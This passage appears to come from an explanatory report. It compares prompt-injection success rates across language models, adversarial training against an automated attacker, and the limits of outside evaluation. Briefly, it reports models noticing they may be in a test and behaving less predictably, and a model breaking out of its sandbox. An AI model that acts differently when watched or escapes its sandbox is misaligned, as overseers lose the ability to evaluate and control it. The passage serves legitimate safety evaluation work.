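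Developers measure resistance to such instructions in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results from one external benchmark:

| Model | Chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
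| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |

The rate fell by more than half between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 but hardly changed between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. OpenAI's large improvement came with its next model, GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that at least one of 15 attempts succeeded in 8.5% of cases, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies used different sets of attacks, which may be why GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% in one comparison and 27.0% in the other. The attacks OpenAI used date from the first months of 2026, before Astra's release, so their inventors probably developed them against older models.

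OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. This is a form of adversarial training, the remedy that has worked best on images. In the company's own tests, which also use GPT-Red, hidden instructions succeeded against Astra 0.21% of the time, down from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra was trained against the same attacker, these tests may overstate its resistance to unfamiliar ones. The ranking of models also depends on the attacks used. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives lower success rates for the two other versions of GPT-5.6 (3.32% and 2.94%) than for Sol, but those versions were less robust than Sol on the external benchmark.

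A model's vulnerability to attack also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and in 78.6% of cases at least one of up to 200 attempts did. If every attempt had the same independent 17.8% chance of success, 16 attempts would be enough for a 95% chance of at least one success. The model must therefore have been much more vulnerable in some cases than in others.

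The Decoder reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of real ones, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Attackers who adapt to a particular model still succeed some of the time, and OpenAI has acknowledged that nobody may ever solve the problem completely. Newer models are not always more robust. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying it observed regressions in how well these November 2026 models resist attempts to bypass their safeguards.

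### Limits of observing deployed models

These improvements show that developers can greatly reduce some kinds of instability in very large networks trained by gradient descent, but they do not show which change was responsible. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the training data only as a "proprietary mix" of sources. For the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5, *Behold Mythos!* lists the number of parameters, the architecture, the data and the training methods as undisclosed. OpenAI changed everything from Astra's pretraining data to its robustness training and the grading in reinforcement learning. Yan and colleagues could change only the optimiser of an image classifier, but outsiders cannot do this with a commercial language model. They also cannot tell whether superposition or anything else inside the network causes the remaining failures.

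A product may also contain more than one network. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that when a safety filter blocks a request to Claude Fable 5.2, an older Claude model answers instead. A harmless rewording could therefore change the answer by triggering the filter, even if neither model is unstable. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that professional testers could not easily tell which model had answered under the Fable 5 name.

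Models may also behave differently in tests. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 remarked more often than other recent Claude models that they might be in a test, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict.

Published figures are selective even when accurate. OpenAI dropped two older prompt-injection tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores on them. That is reasonable, but it makes long-term comparisons harder. Developers also choose which attacks and settings to include, and a success rate in a test is not the probability of a breach in ordinary use. Reports of failures in use rarely include the number of similar requests that went well, so nobody outside the company can calculate a failure rate from them.
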